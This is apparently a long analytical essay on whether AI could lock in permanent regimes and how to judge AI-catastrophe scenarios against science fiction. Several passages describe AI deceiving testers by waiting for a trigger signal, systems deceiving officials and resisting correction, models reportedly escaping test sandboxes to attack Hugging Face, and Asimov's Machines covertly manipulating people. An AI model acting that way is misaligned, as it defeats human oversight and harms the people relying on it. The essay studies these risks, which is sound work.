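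Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the causes of these regimes' downfall were real, but that technology could remove them.

### How small the yearly risk must be

If a regime has the same risk of collapse every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is

*(1 − yearly risk)ⁿ*

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
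|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1.4 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | About 50% |

A regime with a 1% yearly risk of ending would have to become about 14,000 times safer to have even odds of lasting a million years. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, longer than most states have lasted, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,400. Premise 4 could therefore be true and matter to dozens of generations even if the claims about millions of years are wrong.

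A real state's risk of collapse changes as it ages. Scheffer and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that the risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to survive for millennia. They studied 324 pre-modern states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. They suggest that states may become fragile through environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Replacing officials with AI would not automatically fix any of these problems.

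### Preserving the founders' goals

A regime can't pursue its founders' goals for long if it loses track of them. Written records help, but they leave out too much. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a technology invented last year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing whole minds instead. An AI system could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length, until it could judge new ones as they would have. Whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for running a copy of a person's brain on a computer, could even preserve the founders themselves.

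A stored mind consists of bits, and bits occasionally flip by accident. An AI regime could correct these errors by keeping several copies of each bit and resetting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, a plausible rate for ordinary computer memory. Without correction, a bit then has a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without flipping. If the regime keeps three copies of every bit and corrects them daily, about two million of the bits in a petabyte (a million gigabytes) will still go wrong in that time. With five copies, there is a 99.99% chance that none will go wrong.

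An earthquake could destroy all the copies kept in one building, so the regime would also keep the data in several distant places. If there are five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of destruction on any day, and workers can replace a lost site within a day, the chance of losing all five at once in a billion years is about 0.04%. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage, which would be expensive for all of a civilisation's data but cheap for a few crucial minds.

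These calculations assume that failures are independent and that somebody keeps supplying electricity and new hardware. A world war could violate both assumptions. Still, this is the best-supported part of the argument, because engineers already use error correction and backups.

### Staff that share the regime's goals

Preserved goals have no effect unless someone carries them out. Human officials care about their own survival, status and families as well as the regime's goals, and they retire and die. In the second step of the argument, AGI systems that do not age replace these officials. If the systems really shared the regime's goals, they would not join a coup, so rebels would have to defeat the regime by force.

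Nobody yet knows how to build AGI that reliably shares its makers' goals. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a regime seeking permanence would face an easier version of the alignment problem than a company does today, for three reasons:

- AI at roughly human level would be enough, so nobody would have to control a system much cleverer than its supervisors.
- A regime that had already banned rival AI could afford slow and costly methods, such as studying one system's internal workings for years.
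- The system's values would only have to be close to those of its makers. A ruler might prefer a slightly inaccurate copy to a long line of human successors, each of whom could change course.

The first two advantages exist only once the regime is in control. Until then, its founders would have to align AI while competing with others who might be less careful. If they failed, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think misaligned AI would be more likely to end up ruling than a human government with ordinary weaknesses, unless people coordinated not to build such AI. Their paper does not examine whether rule by misaligned AI would be stable.

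### Checks against drift

Even an AI stored without errors can change its goals through learning. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which experience alters. If the same is true of AGI, a system that learns enough to do its job may also end up with different goals. The concepts in a goal can shift too. A system with orders to protect "citizens" might one day have to decide whether digital copies of people are citizens, a question the regime's founders may never have considered.

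For an important decision, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know and ask it to judge. It could also brief several copies differently and let them debate. It could periodically reset the systems that do routine work to a tested state. For jobs that require years of accumulated experience, a supervisor less exposed to possible causes of drift could block dangerous actions.

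The regime could also let copies vote. Suppose each of five copies has a 1% chance of drifting in a given year, independently of the others, and all are reset afterwards. The chance that at least three drift at once is

*10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001*

or about 1 in 100,000. That would still give the regime almost no chance of avoiding such a year for a million years. With seven copies, however, the yearly risk falls to about 1 in 2.9 million, and the chance of getting through a million years rises to 71%.

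Voting among the AI's copies removes only random errors. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year that something makes all the copies drift together, the regime has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, whether it has five copies or five million. Copies of one system are likely to share weaknesses, and an argument that persuades one may well persuade the rest. Giving the copies different information helps a little, but they all need the important facts, and one of those facts may change all their minds.

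Testing could find some shared weaknesses in advance. The regime could place a system in thousands of simulated crises and inspect its internal workings while it decides what to do. A disloyal system might pass the simulations by behaving loyally until it receives a signal that its testers cannot produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number, which the system could check by multiplying them. Inspecting its internal workings might reveal such a plan. In the Anthropic experiment with a hidden objective, the three teams that found the objective had access to the model's internals or its training data, and a ruling institution would have both.

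As a last resort, a regime could keep its AI away from any idea that might change its values. It could stop philosophical inquiry, or even technological progress. A society where nothing new happens would give its rulers little reason to learn anything, though it might never develop the means to leave Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could almost entirely eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they concede that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source.

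### Preventing outside disruption

The last step assumes a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic superiority and wants to keep it. This could be a world government or a single country far ahead of all others.

Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Ord puts the chance that nature will destroy humanity or cause a permanent collapse this century at about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving natural risks for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because it would not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power or stored energy if volcanic dust blocked the sun for several years.

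To threaten the regime, human opponents would have to build weapons, destroy every copy of its essential systems or escape into space to found a rival civilisation. The most extreme way to stop them would be to have an AI watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A 100-fold fall would reduce the annual cost to $7 trillion, and AGI might also make the economy much larger.

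A regime might need far less surveillance than this, since most people cannot threaten a world power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about cybersecurity. An attack that could cripple a highly centralised world might do little damage to one with many independent governments.

A regime that nobody can overthrow need not be a dictatorship, since the same techniques could preserve a democracy.

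The argument establishes at most that such a regime is feasible. Its strongest form assumes that alignment is solved and one institution is already dominant, and *AGI and Lock-in* says little about how likely either is. The paper is most confident that a regime could last a few million years on Earth, since a completely stagnant society could last that long. Lasting a trillion years would also require space travel and good luck with alien civilisations, and the paper gives at least a 20% chance that this is feasible.

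### From a temporary hold to a permanent one

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* makes the argument more concrete and adds other ways power or values could become permanent. In its main example, a world power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, then builds every police and military robot to obey that constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places. When a later version has to interpret the text, officials reload the original and compare the two versions' answers, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he meant.

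Rulers could also avoid dying by copying their minds. If Stalin had been able to do this in the 1950s, every member of the Politburo and every police officer could have been a copy of him. Medicine might eventually keep biological rulers alive just as long. A ruler who expects to live for centuries also has a selfish reason to plan that far ahead.

Values could become permanent even if people went on dying. New generations now grow up with somewhat different beliefs from their parents, and this may be one of the main ways moral views improve. If parents could choose their children's values, or if AI systems made up most of the population and companies chose their values, that source of change might disappear without a dictator ordering it. People could also choose to make themselves incapable of doubting their beliefs, perhaps under pressure from others who had already done so.

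A regime would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the last and carries a 5% risk of collapse. The regime then has a 42% chance of surviving 17 periods, which total more than 1.3 million years. If the risk also halves each period, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, the regime in theory has a 90% chance of lasting forever.

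The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. But the calculation assumes that a regime can use its security in each period to become even more secure in the next. Past rulers who controlled their countries for decades did not manage this, and further effort may not make some causes of collapse any less likely. If the regime cannot reduce its yearly risk of collapse below 0.1%, the second row of the table applies, whatever other precautions it takes.

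MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that events within the lifetimes of people now alive will shape the very long run. He estimates, based on judgment rather than a model, that a third of the expected variance in the future's value will be settled this century. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, removing a third of it would narrow the typical spread of outcomes by only about 18%.

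80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime at below 1%, based on a calculation it calls highly simplified. This is compatible with MacAskill's view that much of the future will be settled soon, because he also includes benign constitutions, treaties and the division of space among several powers as ways it could be settled.

However, lock-in may become more likely the longer a free society lasts, because the society could become permanently fixed in any year and could not then change back. If the chance of this is 0.1% each year, the chance that it will have happened within a thousand years is 63%. This reasoning assumes that a permanent state is possible and that the yearly chance stays the same, but that chance could fall towards zero if people found ways to protect their freedom to change.

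### Competition and decay

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal AI would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that cities, companies and nations can outlive any person and still change their values greatly. Programmers also keep changing software until it becomes so tangled that they replace it, even though software does not age.

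Error correction does not answer this objection, because most of the changes that ruin software are deliberate. Programmers add a feature or adapt the program to new hardware, and each change makes the next one harder. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson finds similar decay in legal systems, ageing firms and empires, and asks whether a world government would suffer from it too. A regime could restore its original AI, but that AI would then have to run a world it was not built for. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the regime could slow the world down until the original AI could cope. That might work for a regime that cares only about staying the same, but one with other goals would give up a lot by doing so.

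Hanson's other objection is that competition could change a civilisation's values even if each AI system's values stayed fixed. *On Value Drift* (2018) grants that engineers might build AI whose values are stored separately and never change, but some of these systems could still gain influence while others lost it. Suppose a group of AI systems with different values from the rest begins with 1% of all resources, and its resources grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. After a thousand years, the group would have more than 99% of all resources.

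A dominant institution could stop this by controlling who grows, so the argument depends heavily on dominance. Hanson doubts that any one power will get that far ahead, because innovations have mostly been small and easy to copy, and rivals would probably catch up. He also warns against creating a central power to protect the world from bad values, since that power could itself impose a lock-in. He thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger when he recommends limiting competition so that humanity can reflect before it commits itself.

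Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, agrees that technology is less likely to remove competition than any other source of change. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued in a series of essays that AI could make this century the most important in history. He calls lock-in one of the weakest points of that case and his own earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He argues that most of the case would hold without lock-in, because the handover from people to something very different would matter even if the future after it could still change.

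Karnofsky gives three reasons why military competition might end. The first developer of advanced AI could quickly gain the equivalent of a several-century lead. The great powers, aware of that danger, might agree to divide up the galaxy and leave each other alone. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill makes a similar point about defence, and adds that one country could lock in its own regime without ruling the world if it could keep others out indefinitely. On Earth, the advantages of defences such as castles and trenches have so far been temporary.

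If competition continues, the long-run future may still be predictable. Karnofsky suggests that the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings might end up populating most of the galaxy, whatever anyone intended. This outcome would be permanent even though no regime maintained it. It would support the idea that AI could determine the long-run future, but not the claim that someone could choose that future and preserve it.

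The objection from competition is therefore still the most serious. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how a dominant institution could stay dominant, but they do not show that one will arise.

### Do effects wash out?

The most general objection is that history is full of conquests, reforms and new religions, so the effects of nearly any choice seem to fade over time. MacAskill replies that a period of constant change can end, just as a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins but the ball always settles in one slot. People have been unable to control the distant future because they die, cannot choose their successors' values and keep running into surprises. If technology removes these limits, past turmoil is a poor guide to how long a future regime could last.

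Friction eventually stops a roulette wheel. Societies could settle in a similar way at technological maturity, the point at which people or AI have made every major invention and no discovery can upset the balance of power again. Nobody knows how far off that point is. Society may instead be like the weather, which has been changing for billions of years without settling. MacAskill's reply shows that the washing-out objection cannot rest on history alone, but it doesn't show that the turmoil will stop.

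MacAskill also argues that many people who raise this objection apply it inconsistently. They often make an exception for AI takeover, which they regard as a lasting disaster. But a civilisation of machines would probably follow a takeover, so calling the takeover a lasting loss means predicting which kind of civilisation would be better in the long run. People who make that prediction need a reason why worlds under different human governments could not differ just as lastingly.

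Moral convergence would also weaken the case. If careful thinkers eventually reach similar conclusions wherever they start, then who holds power at first matters less, provided that those in power keep thinking. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that such convergence is possible, for example if there are moral facts that any sufficiently thoughtful mind would discover. Their claim that a regime could preserve almost any values would then apply only to regimes that refuse to think about certain questions. This is not very reassuring, because rulers with indefensible values would have the strongest reason to forbid those questions.

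### The lack of any precedent

No government has ever run on AGI, and no AI system has held responsibility long enough to show whether it would keep its goals for even a century. One partial precedent is the United States, whose founders, MacAskill notes, wrote liberal values into a constitution that has helped preserve them, in recognisable form, for more than two centuries. But Americans have amended and reinterpreted that constitution many times, so it is weak evidence about how long a constitution enforced by machines would preserve its values.

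It would take a very long time to learn from experience how likely AI institutions are to fail. If 100 independent AI institutions each ran for ten years without a failure, observers would have 1,000 years of combined experience. By a standard statistical rule, they could then be 95% confident only that the yearly risk of failure was below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below 1 in 1.4 million would require more than four million years of combined experience without a failure.

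Simulations could provide those years much faster, because developers can run thousands of copies at high speed. But they would cover only the situations somebody had thought to simulate, and past regimes often fell to events their rulers had not foreseen.

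## What separates a serious scenario from science fiction

Nobody can observe an AI-run regime for a thousand years, or start a nuclear war to see what AI advisers would recommend. Arguments about such outcomes have to rely on scenarios, as films and novels do. Critics can therefore dismiss the arguments as science fiction, and campaigners can use the excitement of films to make weak arguments more persuasive. Premise 5, that none of this needs a conscious or hostile machine, distances the concern from its most famous fictional version, but it doesn't show that the other premises have better support than a film plot.

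### The Terminator picture

In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer called Skynet, which controls America's nuclear weapons, becomes self-aware, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. Robots then hunt the survivors. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet's operators panicked and tried to switch it off, and that Skynet fired at Russia because the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies at home. People tend to remember a simpler story, in which a machine becomes self-aware, hates people and attacks them.

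| Feature of the films | Do the earlier arguments need it? |
|---|---|
| The machine becomes conscious | No |
| It hates or fears people | No |
| It has robot bodies | No; a chatbot's text was enough to set off the boarding operation against the Chinese ship |
| It attacks suddenly | Only some arguments about war and coups do |
| It is far more capable than today's AI | Some do, such as the argument about permanent regimes |
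| It resists people who try to stop it | Some do, such as the automated law enforcement scenario |
| People give it control over something vital | Nearly always, at least in effect |
| People react too late | Yes |

The last two rows matter most to the arguments, though they are the least memorable parts of the films. *We're on the brink of an artificial intelligence arms race* (Kaspersen, 2016) makes a similar point about *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. It argues that advanced AI may be more likely to ruin humanity because people overlook some implication of the goals they set than because it develops its own.

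The automated law enforcement systems deceive officials and resist correction only because reported crime would rise if people took over again. A critic could still call them hostile, but engineers looking for this danger would examine the systems' target rather than search for signs of anger. Control over resources can help a system reach many different goals, though Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power. Premise 5 is right as worded, but some of the scenarios do need machines that pursue goals persistently and cleverly.

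*WarGames* (1983) comes closer to the serious arguments. In a surprise drill, 22% of American nuclear missile officers fail to launch, so the military replaces them with a computer. A teenager who thinks he has found an unreleased video game then starts a simulated nuclear war on the computer. It cannot tell the game from reality and tries to win by launching real missiles. It gives up only after simulating every possible war and finding that nobody wins. The computer is not malicious. It resembles the learning machine Wiener imagined 23 years earlier, which wins by the rules of a war game but destroys the country.

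These stories often give machines human bodies and hatred, partly for practical reasons. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which summarises four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, explains that people take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, that imaginary machines often do human jobs, and that film and television need actors. Humanlike machines appear as early as Homer's *Iliad*, which has golden servants with minds and voices. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and destroy their masters.

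A single villain also makes the solution look simple, because somebody can just switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this often works for a program on a known computer. But switching off a program does not undo what other people and programs have already done with its output. It can also cause harm if a hospital or a power company depends on the program, even if everyone involved has the authority to switch it off.

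### Asimov's harmless machines

A scenario in which people quietly lose control to AI can be as much science fiction as one about murderous robots. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines plan the economies of the world's four regions. War, unemployment and famine have disappeared. People still hold all the offices, and they follow the Machines' advice because it works.

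Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small faults. A steel company has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is behind schedule, and a mercury mine is producing too little. He suspects that a movement opposed to the Machines is ignoring their instructions to discredit them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines already allow for disobedience. They are causing the faults themselves, to move their opponents out of influential jobs with as little harm as possible. They must not harm humanity, and they have concluded that humanity would suffer if it lost them. Nobody can check their reasoning, because ten generations of machines each designed a more complicated successor.

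Subject matter cannot separate serious scenarios from science fiction, because fiction has covered the same subjects. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), people keep formal authority but lose effective authority, AI builds better AI, and nobody can reverse the loss of control, all without a hostile machine. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks the result may be wonderful, while the political leader Stephen Byerley is horrified. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) described people who depend on one vast system, worship it and are helpless when it fails. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels show a society that benevolent AI governs.

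A serious scenario, unlike science fiction, has to justify each step. Asimov's Machines are safe because his First Law of Robotics forbids robots to harm people, and he could simply declare that it works. Kanta Dihal, a researcher on AI in fiction, calls the Laws "a storytelling device" in University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and is uneasy that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them. A novelist has to make the world of the story consistent, but does not have to show that engineers could build it. The gradual disempowerment argument has much the same plot as Asimov's story, but its defenders have to explain why employers would replace people and why voters could not stop it. Economists can check parts of that explanation against wages and employment.

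### Five tests

A reader can ask five questions about any scenario:

1. Does it explain how each step would cause the next?
2. Does each step have its own evidence?
3. Has anything similar happened before?
4. What would count against it?
5. Does it come with a reasoned probability, or an admission that nobody can give one?

The first question matters because a named mechanism gives experts something specific to dispute. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a much cleverer AI might trick a laboratory worker into making and releasing a deadly virus. He said scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, replied that biological parts do not assemble themselves. He said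 the order, temperature and surroundings must all be right, and that if this were easy, designing medicines would be easy too. Larsen has some evidence for the first step, but none for the later ones, including a virus that kills everyone.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Forecasts of human extinction cannot fully meet this standard because nobody would be left to confirm them, but the steps towards extinction can still be testable. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards. According to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, they added that this could change if states made AI part of the decision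 to launch, or if AI gained unauthorised access. Either development would therefore be a reason to reconsider RAND's conclusion.

Probability estimates are harder to judge. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. In the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a RAND specialist in the security risks of new technology, says such figures are "better understood as prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. Vermeer's own team had acknowledged that extinction "cannot be ruled out".

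Even waiting would settle little. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to one forecast of 10% and another of 1%. Ten years of survival would be 90% likely if the first were right and 99% likely if the second were. Afterwards the reader should still give the first forecast a credence of

*0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48*

or 48%, barely less than before. A number without reasons therefore mostly tells readers how worried somebody is. An honest "nobody knows" with a clear mechanism is more useful.

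### A chain of failures put to the test

Sienicki and Sienicki break their scenario into steps, which makes it a good test case. A system pursues something its makers did not intend. Tests miss the problem, restrictions fail, and the authorities let the system operate anyway. People then fail to stop it, and humanity cannot preserve or rebuild what it needs.

The third step has a recent precedent. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), OpenAI reported in summer 2026 that experimental models had broken out of their secure test environments, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. The table lists the best evidence for each step and what would count against it.

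| What goes wrong | Best evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues an unintended goal | Many systems have met a stated target in unwanted ways | Training that keeps behaviour within intended limits in unfamiliar situations |
| Tests miss the problem | GPT-5.2 was restrained in crisis simulations until it faced a deadline | Tests that reliably predict behaviour after release |
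| Restrictions fail | The attack on Hugging Face | Years without an escape despite determined attempts |
| Authorities let it operate | Officials kept Robodebt going after their own lawyers' warnings | Regulators who regularly block unsafe systems |
| People cannot stop it in time | Knight Capital's program ran for 45 minutes | Successful shutdown drills that keep essential services running |
| Humanity cannot recover | None | Past recoveries from wars and plagues |

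The scenario does well on the first question and fairly well on the next two, up to the fourth step. The fifth step has only small-scale evidence, since people regained control in all these incidents, and the sixth has none. Research on accidents and connected networks explains how one failure can spread to others, but Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise that this research does not show humanity could never recover.

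The evidence also comes from very different systems. Robodebt was a simple calculation, and Knight's program was a trading tool with an old fault. These cases show that each safeguard can fail somewhere, but not that one system could get past all of them. The Los Angeles Times column disputes even the clearest case, the attack on Hugging Face. It argues that the AI systems accused of "going rogue" were still under the control of developers who had encouraged their behaviour and stopped paying attention. If so, the attack is better evidence of careless management than of a machine with its own aims. It is still evidence that restrictions can fail, since the third step does not depend on a motive.

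Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability for the fifth question. They also warn against treating the safeguards as independent, because a shared cause could defeat them all at once, as with the copies of a regime's AI. For example, a war could cut communications and distract governments.

Their paper partly concedes the charge of science fiction. Stories about future machines can be much more detailed than the evidence justifies, and nobody should present them as forecasts. But researchers can still study the separate steps by measuring how often supervisors detect a specified kind of dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it once they know, and how quickly a service recovers. If supervisors detected 90% of cases and stopped 90% of those, 19% would still get through. That figure would apply only to the systems and conditions tested, but engineers could try to lower it.

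### Why detail misleads

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The second scenario cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983 and called the error the conjunction fallacy. The longer story felt more plausible because the invasion gave analysts a reason for the break in relations.

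Each step added to a scenario lowers its total probability. With five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the total is only about 33%. This is a good reason to distrust a long, precise story about how AI will end civilisation. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) similarly criticises "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals", such as arguments that assume first that today's language models will lead to AGI and then that AGI will be deadly.

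But rejecting one story does not refute the general concern. If there are three independent routes to a bad outcome, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is

*1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27*

or 27%. So a critic who shows that a killer virus is implausible has said little about war or a coup. Defenders can abuse this reasoning too, by listing routes until the total looks frightening. Each route needs its own support, and routes are rarely independent. Suppose all three require a kind of AI that has only a 20% chance of ever existing, and that each would then have a 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 17.5%.

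Campaigners therefore struggle to decide how much detail to give. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at its work, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". If campaigners leave out the details, people ask how the disaster could happen, but adding them makes the scenario less likely and easier to mock. A sensible compromise is to describe one route as an example and say how much of the total risk it is meant to represent. People who predict safety face the same problem, because a story in which a minor accident alarms the public, parliament passes a good law and companies obey it also has several steps.

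Treating fiction as evidence is another error, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of extinction, described in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People who bring up *The Terminator* in a discussion of AI often treat it as if it were a case from history. But a screenwriter chose its events to make a good film, so they aren't evidence of what is likely. Even people who reject the film can let it narrow the discussion by asking only whether the future will look like that. A scenario's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it.

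Yudkowsky's later work has faced similar scrutiny. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the scenario *AI 2027*. El Louadi divides the argument the two works share into three steps, an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, and challenges each separately, which is fairer than dismissing a scenario by comparing it to a film.

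### Hopes, fears and public opinion

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Living much longer | Losing one's human identity |
| A life without work | Becoming superfluous |
| Having every desire met | People no longer needing each other |
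| Power over others | The machines turning against their owners |

Each hope turns into its corresponding fear if people lose control. Only the last fear resembles *The Terminator*. The second fear is close to the worry about bargaining power, and also has a long history in fiction.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people about these ideas, weighting the sample to represent the British population. Among the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% mentioned robots. Respondents then judged a short statement of each hope and fear. The statement about an uprising was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of those asked, 44% had heard this idea, 45% were concerned about it and 30% thought it likely, while 16% thought it unlikely. A larger share, 51%, was concerned about relying too much on machines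 and having them replace people.

Someone who expected AI to become a better strategist than any general could agree with the statement, which mentions neither consciousness nor an attack. These results therefore do not show that a third of Britons expected a robot war. Films may have influenced people less directly than critics assume. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when describing AI, and two of them named *The Terminator*. But people can absorb an idea from a film without naming it, and the survey could not measure that.

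Jobs were still the main worry about AI in 2026. Bobby Duffy of King's College London, who co-wrote a new British survey, told Euronews (2026) that people were more fearful than excited about AI, mainly because of jobs. According to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, half the public thought job losses from AI would do more economic harm than a normal recession, and one in five expected them to come fast enough to cause civil unrest.

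Experts also disagree about which AI risks are most worrying. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose, from a list of 24, the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one AI expert said the biggest misconception was that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This is only one selected answer, but it describes the confusion that premise 5 addresses.

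#### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common criticism that frightening stories about the future draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

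Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, one measure of concern, the rated impact of immediate harms, was 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

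This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make readers forget present problems. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and no evidence about the effect on budgets or parliamentary time, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulation are still an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that people could cause some distraction by speaking only about abstract future systems and playing down current harms. But it argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction for the recent surge of interest and investment in AI.

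Hoes used the label even when announcing these results, writing on social media that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding but called the phrase "totally inappropriate". These two reactions are consistent, because an experiment on what people worry about cannot show whether the worry is justified.

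Warning people about extinction may be a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. These findings don't show which danger is greater, because a message about a minor risk can still persuade well.

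### Hoaxes, killer robots and Skynet in 2026

The argument over the label became a political fight in September 2026. After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Two days later, President Trump responded in six social media posts. RTL Today reports that he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and rejected the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president.

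Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* objects that Trump was answering images from films and ignoring AI's existing uses in war and surveillance. The objection is fair. The arguments about false alarms, wages and courts do not depend on marching robots, so ruling out the robots does not refute them. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by saying that "we've all seen this movie before", meaning a familiar cycle of media panic more than a particular film. Past panics are a reason to check a new warning carefully, but they do not show that it is false.

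Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Some of his opponents share this suspicion. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the arguments "sci-fi" in Gulf News and said they help the leading companies recruit. Motives are a good reason to discount testimony from inside the industry, but not evidence that outsiders can check. The same suspicion applies to Trump, who had spent millions of dollars on shares in technology companies, The New Republic reports. In the following weeks his government agreed with China to open a channel for discussing AI, and AI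 companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House that created no supervisory body, according to Common Dreams.

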